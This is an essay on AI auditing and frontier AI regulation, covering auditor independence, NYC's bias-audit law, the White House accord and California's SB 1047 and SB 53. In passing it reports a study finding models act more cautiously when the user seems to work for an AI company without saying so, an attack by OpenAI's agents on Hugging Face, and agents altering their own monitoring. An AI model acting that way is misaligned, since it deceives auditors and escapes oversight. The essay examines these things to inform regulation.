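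An auditor needs a standard that defines what is good enough. "Effective monitoring" might mean catching half of all escape attempts or 99.9% of them. Without an agreed figure, the auditor can either report only that a monitoring system exists or invent a standard. If auditors invent their own standards, two of them may reach opposite verdicts on the same company. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that AI has no accepted standard for a rigorous audit.

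An auditor without access can check only the company's description of the system. If engineers switched off the monitoring during their largest training runs, the auditor would not learn this from a slide presentation. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to the staff.

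Auditors also need the competence to understand the answers they get. An accountant can confirm that somebody reviewed every alert without knowing whether a capable agent would have triggered one. Models may also behave differently for auditors. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be, and found that answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The differences were small on average, but newer models no longer mention in their reasoning that they have recognised the user. An auditor may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public gets, much as the air monitors recorded cleaner air every sixth day.

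An auditor who lacks independence has a reason to test only the easy cases. A false pass can be worse than no audit, because officials who trust it may stop looking for problems.

Finally, audits have to lead to action when they find faults. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. Unless companies also fix what the testers find and outsiders hear about failed checks, she says, evaluations risk "ending up as a checkbox exercise".

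### Control and paperwork about control

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made a broader version of Bogen's complaint in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors could not examine all the work of such large organisations, so they examined the systems the organisations used to supervise themselves, which Power called the "control of control".

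A hospital auditor, for example, might check that there is a procedure for reviewing surgical errors, that a senior doctor signs each review and that a committee receives it. A hospital could pass all three checks even if its surgeons hide their errors. Power argues that an audit can in this way certify the paperwork about controls instead of the controls themselves. Staff then spend more of their time producing records that an auditor can check. When an audit misses a scandal, people usually demand more auditing, so the practice can continue despite its failures.

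Power was interpreting a trend, and his book does not measure how often audits fail. Checking a control is also sensible if the auditor tests it. A bank's auditor can slip a fake payment into the system to learn whether the bank would catch a real one, instead of just confirming that it has a fraud policy. An AI auditor could similarly have an agent attempt an escape, rather than only read the safety plan.

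### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from Gujarat, where the pollution board in the inspection experiment also relied on private auditors. From 1996, highly polluting plants had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the plant and the board.

The scheme's written rules were strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certification for filing a false report, and a plant that filed no report could have its water and electricity cut off.

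*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the reports were nevertheless close to worthless. Both plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the readings, and some auditors had evidently not taken them. The board believed the reports were inaccurate and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

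The researchers changed the arrangement for a random half of 473 plants, over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid a flat fee, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

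In the comparison group, where plants still chose and paid their auditors, 29% of readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, many of them just under it. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, a summary by a research centre that helped to fund the study, adds that auditors under the old system reported violations at 7% of plants when 59% were over the standard.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%, leaving about 6% of readings that falsely showed compliance. The plants then reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to the 42nd. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report.

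Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at once. They reported more honestly on the plants the researchers had assigned to them, where the client could no longer dismiss them, so better auditors cannot explain the result.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose an auditor makes $100 a year from each of 15 plants, and honestly reporting a violation would lose it one plant's business for two years, or $200. If the board has a 1% chance of detecting a lie and would then bar the auditor for two years, at a loss of $3,000, lying costs $30 on average, so the auditor lies. Under the new arrangement, the plant cannot take its business elsewhere, so an honest report costs the auditor nothing, and a 20% chance of a re-check raises the expected cost of lying to $600.

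Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package and could not separate their effects, so a government that copied only the random assignment might see a much smaller benefit. The experiment also made auditors more independent in a system that already had the other things an audit needs. In Gujarat, the law set a limit for each pollutant, auditors could enter the plants, the readings required ordinary laboratory skills, and the board could close a plant. AI auditing lacks independence and most of these other conditions.

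In January 2015 the state's pollution board issued guidelines based on the study, with random assignment of auditors, no negotiation over fees and random checks by independent technical staff. The guidelines allowed fixed fees as an alternative to the central pool, so a plant might still pay its auditor directly. Guidelines are also an output rather than a reduction in pollution, and IGC, as a funder, has an interest in presenting them as a success. Still, the regulator adopted a reform that few voters would notice because there was good evidence that it worked, so officials evidently do not always need public attention to act.

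### Bias audits in New York City

New York City began enforcing an AI audit law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results, and must tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

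The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.70. Under an old federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post the 0.70 and keep using the tool without violating it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

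The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some probably used no such software. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company whose managers glance at the scores before choosing can conclude that it needs no audit. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

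The city had made little effort to find violations. The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public agencies, reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025) that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints and had received two in two years. Few complaints were likely, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was responsible. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the right department.

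The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors had a written law to work from, could judge the evidence for themselves, and did not depend on the department for their pay. These are good conditions for an audit, but the law had not provided them for audits of the hiring tools.

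Small fines were probably not the main problem. They start at no more than $500 but rise to as much as $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year could cost an employer more than $500,000. But an employer that expected no inspection had little reason to worry about fines. Anyone could check compliance with the council's rule from a web page, yet for two years almost nobody in the city government checked properly.

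### What six AI companies have promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks much more of an auditor than a ratio. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
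2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everybody's reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

This design fits Power's account of auditing, since three of its four layers consist of people checking other people's checks. Those three depend on the first layer, but the accord does not set a level of performance that that layer's controls must reach. Unlike New York City's audit, the fourth layer does provide a consequence, because a board can dismiss a chief executive who ignores a serious finding. But directors also have a duty to shareholders, who may lose money if a model is released late.

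The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns xAI) made:

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Its size and powers |
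| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor examines and when the work must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls | Whether the controls will work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How demanding they are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

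Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. The commitments don't give auditors the right to see particular records or interview particular staff, and they don't require the findings to be published. The auditor's job is also uncertain. In September, the job was to assess whether the controls work. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes it as "to monitor model safety", which sounds like continuous work and would need many more people.

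Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and would profit from stricter rules on who may provide it. Her interest does not weaken her criticism of the accord, which anyone can check against the text, but it gives more reason to discount her view that assurance firms should have a large part in the work.

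At least one signatory had already described stronger terms. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Chiodo thinks this exception concedes too much to the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Some redaction is unavoidable, because a full account of how a model helps with a biological weapon would be dangerous. A third party could decide what to remove, but the accord does not mention one.

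### People who know enough and owe nothing

Those evaluators may be hard to find. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs somebody to match every role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role's work. People with those skills can usually earn more by building models. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but a developer is exempt if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

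People with the skills to audit AI developers tend to know each other. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replies that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives nonetheless think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies.

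These conflicts are weaker than the one in Gujarat, because no one has shown that METR would lose income by reporting bad news. But even an evaluator funded by grants needs access to a model, which only the developer can give. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her that they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026).

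Large consulting and accounting firms are more distant from the AI research community but depend more on fees. Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI for its clients, told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and omit problems such as how often a model writes insecure software. The criticism may be fair, but it also advertises Booz Allen's own service. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers test one another's models. Rivals would be competent and eager to find faults, perhaps too eager, but few companies would want to show them an unreleased model.

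Gujarat's remedy would help with fees and access. If developers paid into a common pool and a public body assigned the auditors, no developer could shop for a lenient auditor or refuse to readmit a harsh one. This arrangement would work less well with six companies than with hundreds of factories, because an auditor who offends one developer may soon want a job there or need its cooperation on the next assignment. It would also do nothing about friendships between auditors and developers' staff. The random re-checks might matter more, since a second team that repeats a fifth of the tests can expose leniency whether it comes from friendship or money.

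### Registering auditors in California

On 9 September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out audits that companies need to comply with state law. Other laws determine which companies must be audited.

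Governor Newsom's office said California's new AI laws set the nation's first standards for third-party AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York City had defined a bias audit three years earlier, though only for hiring tools. Newsom had good reason to claim credit, since about three in four Californians said in a survey last spring that the government should require testing of advanced models. Audits therefore seem to interest voters more than compute thresholds do.

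A register of auditors can keep out people who are plainly unqualified, but Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and 29% of their readings were falsely clean. It matters more whether California decides who chooses and pays the auditors. Newsom told a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced companies and whether to set a standard for an adequate audit. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking for standards for independent evaluators.

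The software industry's trade association opposed both laws, arguing that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The worry about duplication is reasonable, though the association's members would also save money if no standard were adopted. OpenAI supported the laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. According to Rubio-Licht, it also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would make outside evaluation compulsory for frontier developers. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision. Such a body could assign auditors, as Gujarat did, but it could also let the largest companies write an easy test.

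### Hiring auditors before there are standards

The six companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. This looks like the order a politician would choose, because a president can announce six signed contracts in January but would get no news coverage for a good standard.

The order is weaker evidence than it looks. No auditor could start on 31 December and reach a useful verdict within a month, and one who starts early can warn a company that its draft standard is impossible to test. Financial auditing developed in the same order. Congress began to require audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public in 1933, but the American accountants' professional body did not adopt general auditing standards until 1948. Congress put the auditors of public companies under an independent oversight board only in 2002, after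 the Enron scandal. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt mandatory rotation of auditors in 2002, though three former SEC chairmen had supported it.

It is normal to hire auditors first and improve the standards later, but in financial auditing the standards took 15 years and the oversight board nearly 70. Financial auditing also had checks that AI auditing lacks. Investors could sue over false accounts from the start, and a company that invented its profits tended to run out of cash, which exposed its auditor as well. An AI company with poor controls may have no visible failure for years, or its first visible failure may be a disaster.

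The choice of deadlines is more revealing. A company can meet all five commitments without anyone showing that any of its controls work. The White House could have asked for a date by which each auditor would report, a public summary and a re-check of some of the results. The first two would have taken almost no effort. Leaving out the re-check and random assignment is easier to excuse, because a re-check requires scarce specialists and random assignment requires a list of qualified auditors, which California does not expect to have until 2029.

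The first two may have been left out because the president did not want to impose much. This explanation is simpler than a bias toward countable steps, since a reporting date would have been just as easy to announce as a hiring date. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu describes the pact as deliberately light-touch. A government with that aim would leave out the reporting date whether or not voters were paying attention, and it could use the signing ceremony to claim credit for what remained.

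The commitments are therefore better evidence of a preference for light regulation than of a preference for counting, though it is easy to hold both. If each auditor reports during 2027 on what it tested, what it could not see and what the company then fixed, hiring the auditors first will have been a normal first step. A second round of dates for meetings and appointments would be much harder to explain as a first step.

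## Other explanations for the form AI laws have taken

The deadlines in the White House accord seemed to reflect a preference for light regulation more than a preference for counting. Laws that bind AI companies might also have come to rely on countable measures without any politician wanting credit for them. Four explanations of this kind are plausible. Each implies which duties will survive when a legislature has to compromise, so the history of a real bill can help to distinguish between them.

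### Four explanations without credit claiming

A company has to know in advance what it could be fined for, and a judge has to be able to decide whether the company did it. If this need for clear rules shapes AI law, we would expect drafters to remove vague duties and keep precise ones, however strict. For example, a ban on training runs above a certain size would be very strict, but a court could apply it easily.

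Developers may also lobby for duties they already meet. A company that already publishes a safety plan loses little when a law requires one, and the requirement may burden a rival that has no plan. If such lobbying shaped the laws, legislators would likely keep the duties that burden large developers least and cut provisions on liability, fines and outsiders' access.

Lawmakers may ask for information first because nobody yet knows which safety measures work. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process. They argue that scientific uncertainty can justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules sooner,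 because process rules produce the missing evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan are much more critical of compute thresholds, but they also think that reducing uncertainty is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. A legislature that reasoned this way would postpone bans and keep rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for audits and near-miss reports.

Finally, unelected officials and technical experts may have written the rules, and busy legislators may have copied them. If so, we would expect the law to follow the experts' advice closely, even where companies dislike it.

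All four explanations predict that laws will require published safety plans, which are fairly clear, cheap, informative and popular with experts. Whether laws require outside audits is a better test of the explanations, because audits produce evidence but can also embarrass the developer.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California debated two AI safety bills in two years, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The first, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and an amendment limited it to those that cost at least $100 million to train. Its two main parts, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, required developers to submit safety plans and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer was careless and such a harm followed, the attorney general could seek damages.

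The bill also required outside audits and a new state board to oversee frontier models. It would have required developers to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). About 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. Eight California members of Congress also wrote to Governor Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", as Mission Local reported.

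California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". But he agreed with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The California Chamber of Commerce said it was "grateful" for the veto (CalChamber, 2024).

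A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also applies regardless of how customers use a model. His first two objections applied to both bills, so they cannot explain why he vetoed one and signed the other. The bills differed mainly in how much they required of companies above the threshold. This difference fits both the lobbying explanation and Casper and colleagues' argument, since a crude threshold does less harm when the duties attached to it are light.

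### How SB 53 changed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their safety practices and outsiders check them. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a much narrower bill, into what his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, called a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement". The release credited the experts' recommendations.

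*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (San Francisco Public Press, 2025) gives the best account of what happened next. SB 53 went to the Assembly's appropriations committee with 260 other bills, and the committee decided in secret what to do with them. SB 53 came out weaker on 29 August. By 5 September it had dozens more additions and deletions, after discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. The Assembly then passed the bill by 57 votes to 7, and the Senate by 29 to 8.

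The table compares SB 53 as signed with SB 1047 and the earlier drafts of SB 53. The last three columns are rough judgements.

| Provision | Result in SB 53 | Easy for voters to grasp? | Cheap for large developers? | Produces evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Kept | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster for researchers | Kept | Partly | Yes | A little |
| Incident reports | Weakened | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
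| Whistleblower protection | Weakened | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Maximum fine | Cut from $10 million to $1 million | Yes | No | No |
| State access to redacted parts of plans | Dropped | No | No | Yes |
| Outside audits | Dropped | Yes | No | Yes |
| Liability for lack of reasonable care | Dropped | Partly | No | A little |
| Ability to turn models off | Dropped | Yes | Mostly | No |
| State board for frontier models | Dropped | Yes | Partly | Partly |

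Cost to industry predicts which provisions the legislature kept much better than appeal to voters does. It kept both of the cheapest provisions and cut most of the expensive ones. If lawmakers had kept whatever would impress voters, they would have kept the off switch, the audits and the board. Newsom put emergency shutdown authority in a headline in 2026, so he evidently thought it had public appeal. The off switch fits the cost explanation less well, because a developer can usually turn off a model on its own computers. Requiring a switch would therefore have cost little until somebody had to use it.

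### The cuts that separate the explanations

If lawmakers wanted information about AI risk, three of the cuts are hard to explain. The July draft required developers to report any theft of or tampering with a model's weights that could create a safety risk. On 5 September lawmakers limited this requirement to cases that caused injury or death. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. A state that wanted to learn about AI risk would therefore want to hear of a theft before anyone was hurt.

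A need for clear rules does not explain this cut either. "Injury or death" is clearer than "could create a safety risk", but a duty to report every theft of model weights would have been clearer still, and the drafters instead chose the wording that produces the fewest reports.

The legislature also deleted a requirement for outside audits, which the Public Press describes as one of the experts' top recommendations. One defence is that AI had no accepted auditing standard, but lawmakers could have delayed the requirement by several years to give companies time to prepare. In the governor's press release, the experts made the measured comment that the finished law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

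The third cut was to the state's access to trade secrets. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see developers' full plans. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from a published plan if they give a reason, and it gives the state no power to read what they removed. The Chamber of Commerce had resisted making companies explain their redactions, saying that no disclosure at all would be better.

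All three cuts reduced what the state could learn and suited developers, which favours lobbying over the other explanations. The evidence is circumstantial, though, as nobody has published a document in which a company asks for a particular deletion. When the Public Press asked who had made the edits and why, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions".

Industry was also divided. Anthropic was the only large developer to publicly support SB 53. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks instead, and Meta launched a political fund to resist AI regulation. The idea that developers wanted a law matching their existing practice fits Anthropic well and the others poorly. It is safer to say that companies' opposition trimmed the bill than that companies designed it. Their positions can also change. After OpenAI's agents attacked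 Hugging Face, the company said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

New York offers a rough comparison because its legislature passed a bill in the same year and knew no more about AI risk than California's did. The bill required reports of events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. It also let state officials read most redacted material and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Scientific uncertainty therefore did not force a legislature to accept California's cuts. New York's final law was closer to California's, which could mean that lobbying later weakened the bill or that the governor wanted the two states' rules to match.

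One amendment made California's bill stricter. A draft had defined a catastrophe as an event that killed or injured more than 100 people. At a committee hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questioned that figure, saying "every life is sacred", and the final number was 50. Wiener's spokesman said "we had to pick a number". The change probably has little effect on safety, because few imaginable AI disasters would harm between 50 and 100 people. But a legislator would find 100 hard to defend in public, whereas hardly anyone heard about the change to reports of stolen weights.

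This contrast suggests how the electoral and lobbying explanations could both be right. Arnold described coalition leaders who hide unpopular choices by making them hard to trace to anyone. Politicians could take credit for a safety law because the votes on SB 53 and its signing were public, and they could give companies much of what they wanted without taking the blame because the committee made its decisions in secret.

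### Where the experts stood

The experts had more influence on the bill's starting point than on its final text. Published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, all typical of what researchers had been recommending, reached the statute in some form. Casper and colleagues include these three in a list of 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI. The list also includes third-party risk assessments, but legislators did not follow the experts' advice when it conflicted with companies' interests.

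The influence of experts is also hard to separate from that of industry. Li co-founded an AI company, World Labs. Casper and colleagues argue that companies shape the evidence governments rely on, because they employ or fund many of the researchers who produce it. If so, a government that follows expert advice may also be following some of industry's preferences, even without any lobbying.

Outside assessment returned in September 2026 with SB 813. The law puts one of the panel's main recommendations into effect, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. But the framework is voluntary, and it came more than a year after the report.

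### What politicians boast about

The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) is direct evidence of credit claiming. It uses "first-in-the-nation" three times, twice for the experts' report and once for the law. California has 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies, 15.7% of American job advertisements in AI and three of the four companies that have been worth more than $3 trillion, according to the release. None of these numbers concerns danger. Newsom had also cited the 32 companies in his veto message, where he mentioned signing "over a dozen bills" on AI in 30 days.

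Other announcements follow the same pattern. Two weeks after SB 53, the California Governor's Office promoted "new landmark legislation" on age checks, suicide protocols and warnings about chatbots in *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025). When Newsom signed the auditing laws of 2026, he spoke of "nation-leading action", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). McNerney also called his voluntary framework "first-in-the-nation". The equivalent figure at the White House was the number of companies that signed the accord, which was six.

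A claim to be first is convenient because anyone can check it on the day of the signing, long before the law has had any effect. But politicians can make that claim about a strong law as easily as a weak one. If SB 53 had kept its audits, it would still have been the first of its kind, and Newsom could have issued almost the same press release. So although the boasts are good evidence that politicians want credit for AI laws, they do little to show that this desire made the laws shallow.

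The political value of announcing safety measures may have made them easier to weaken. The governor's release on California's AI law lists incident reporting and whistleblower protection among its main benefits. Lawmakers had narrowed both in the final weeks, and the whistleblower clause now covers only employees in critical safety roles and excludes contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the gap between the protection the law advertises and the protection it gives. A politician who can announce whistleblower protection whether it is broad or narrow has little electoral reason to fight over who qualifies.

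Wiener claimed some credit for restraint. The Public Press reported that his press release on the final bill presented its lower fines and reduced enforcement powers as achievements, and he told a hearing that the bill was "very light touch". This makes more sense as a message to Governor Newsom, who had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and to the companies that had opposed it, than as an appeal to worried voters. In a survey by the advocacy group TechEquity, 70% of Californians supported strong AI laws. Newsom could not run for a third term, so voters could reward him only if he ran for another office.

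### Wiener's campaign for Congress

In November 2026 Wiener won the San Francisco seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. He had promised "common sense" rules for AI and, unusually for a legislator, had campaigned on an AI law. Pho's *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* (2026) describes him as using his authorship of the first major state AI safety law as a credential.

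It is unclear whether Scott Wiener's AI legislation won him votes. He beat Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat, in a tight race, and both candidates wanted to rein in AI. *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September their canvassers were preparing for harder questions about AI, after an Anthropic researcher raised public alarm about AI companies. But several of those companies are based in San Francisco, so its voters probably hear more about AI than most.

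The reward from donors is easier to see. Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, put more than $3 million into supporting Wiener. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reported him saying that the group supported him because he had written and passed AI rules before any other American legislator. This fits Simas and colleagues' suggestion that credit claims reach organised interests more than ordinary voters. It also combines two of the explanations, because Public First Action receives substantial funding from Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates.

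Wiener's campaign does not fit well with the idea that seeking credit leads politicians toward paperwork. He favoured testing and audits, but he also wanted a powerful federal regulator and a duty to build a kill switch. Since the election he has gone further. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants to cap the compute used for AI research and training, and to block AI systems from improving themselves until strong safeguards exist. A compute cap is countable, but it would restrain companies far more than a safety plan does. These are still promises, and as Mayhew pointed out, a politician can win approval for a position without putting it into effect.

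Newsom also moved towards stricter regulation after the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The attack gave him some of the evidence he had asked for in 2024, but it also alarmed the public, so a governor who cared only about blame would have acted at the same time. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that evidence was guiding him. Its *California's AI Contradiction* argues that an executive order he signed about 18 months after the veto lacked the analytical foundation he had demanded of Wiener.

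### Laws in other political systems

If elections caused countable AI rules, such rules should be most common where elections matter most. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues looked for their 15 evidence-gathering measures, most of which require developers to document something, in seven jurisdictions. The EU had nine in full and five in part. China had three in full, including registration of models. Britain, Canada and the United States had only one each, a government institute for AI safety, although the United States had also proposed two reporting rules. All three countries hold competitive elections, so elections alone do not produce countable duties. A defender of the electoral explanation could reply that few voters were thinking about AI at the time, and several American states have since passed laws.

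The European Commission, whose members do not stand for election, proposed the AI Act in 2021. It borrowed much of the design from EU laws on products such as machinery and toys, under which a manufacturer assesses its product, keeps a technical file and adds a mark of conformity. Officials who had used this method for decades had an obvious reason to use it again. This supports the explanation based on officials and experts, and the one based on clear lines.

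The EU is an imperfect test of whether electoral incentives explain the form of AI laws, because the compute threshold was added late in negotiations that included the elected European Parliament and ministers from elected governments. Commissioners also enjoy credit. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, had no voters to please, but when the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, he announced that the EU was the first continent with clear rules for AI, a boast that closely resembles Newsom's.

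Governments also copy each other, so these cases are not independent. SB 1047 took its threshold of 10^26 FLOP from President Biden's executive order, and SB 53 and New York's law then adopted it too. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, offered California's law as a "blueprint" for policies elsewhere. Borrowing a number saves a legislature the work of defending a new one, which is another reason countable rules spread even if voters don't push for them.

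China is the strongest evidence that elections are not a necessary cause. Its officials do not face competitive elections, yet they require companies to file their models, and they publish running totals of the filings.

Chinese officials, however, depend on their superiors for promotion. Pollution monitors in Chinese cities came under more pressure where officials were young enough to hope for promotion. A total of filings could help an official in Beijing just as a count of signed bills helps a governor. China's example is therefore evidence against the narrow claim that voters cause countable AI rules, but not against the wider claim that officials favour work they can show to whoever controls their careers.

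## Measures that are hard to count, and whether they work better

Officials who favour work they can show make the public less safe only if they neglect other work that would have reduced risk more. In AI, the main candidates for that other work are hard to judge from outside, although each has something nearby that is easy to count:

| Measure | What it could involve | What an outsider could count |
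|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | Few employees can copy the weights, and alarms sound when anyone tries | Security certificates |
| Rules for using models inside the company | Agents have narrow permissions and cannot change their own monitoring | Written policies |
| Skilled staff at the regulator | Officials can repeat a company's tests and notice what is missing | Posts filled |
| Continuous supervision | The same officials follow a company all year and demand changes | Meetings held |
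| Evaluators inside laboratories | Outsiders have logins, desks and permission to question staff | Evaluators placed |
| Protection for whistleblowers | An engineer can report a danger without losing their job | Reports received |
| Liability | A company pays for harm it carelessly causes | Lawsuits won |

Even a simple security measure can be invisible to outsiders. One example is a limit on how fast data can leave a data centre. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes, so the weights fill 2 terabytes. If the limit is 1 gigabyte an hour, a thief who got in would need 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, to copy them, and security staff would have that long to notice. But nobody outside the company could tell whether engineers had switched the limit off to speed up some other job.

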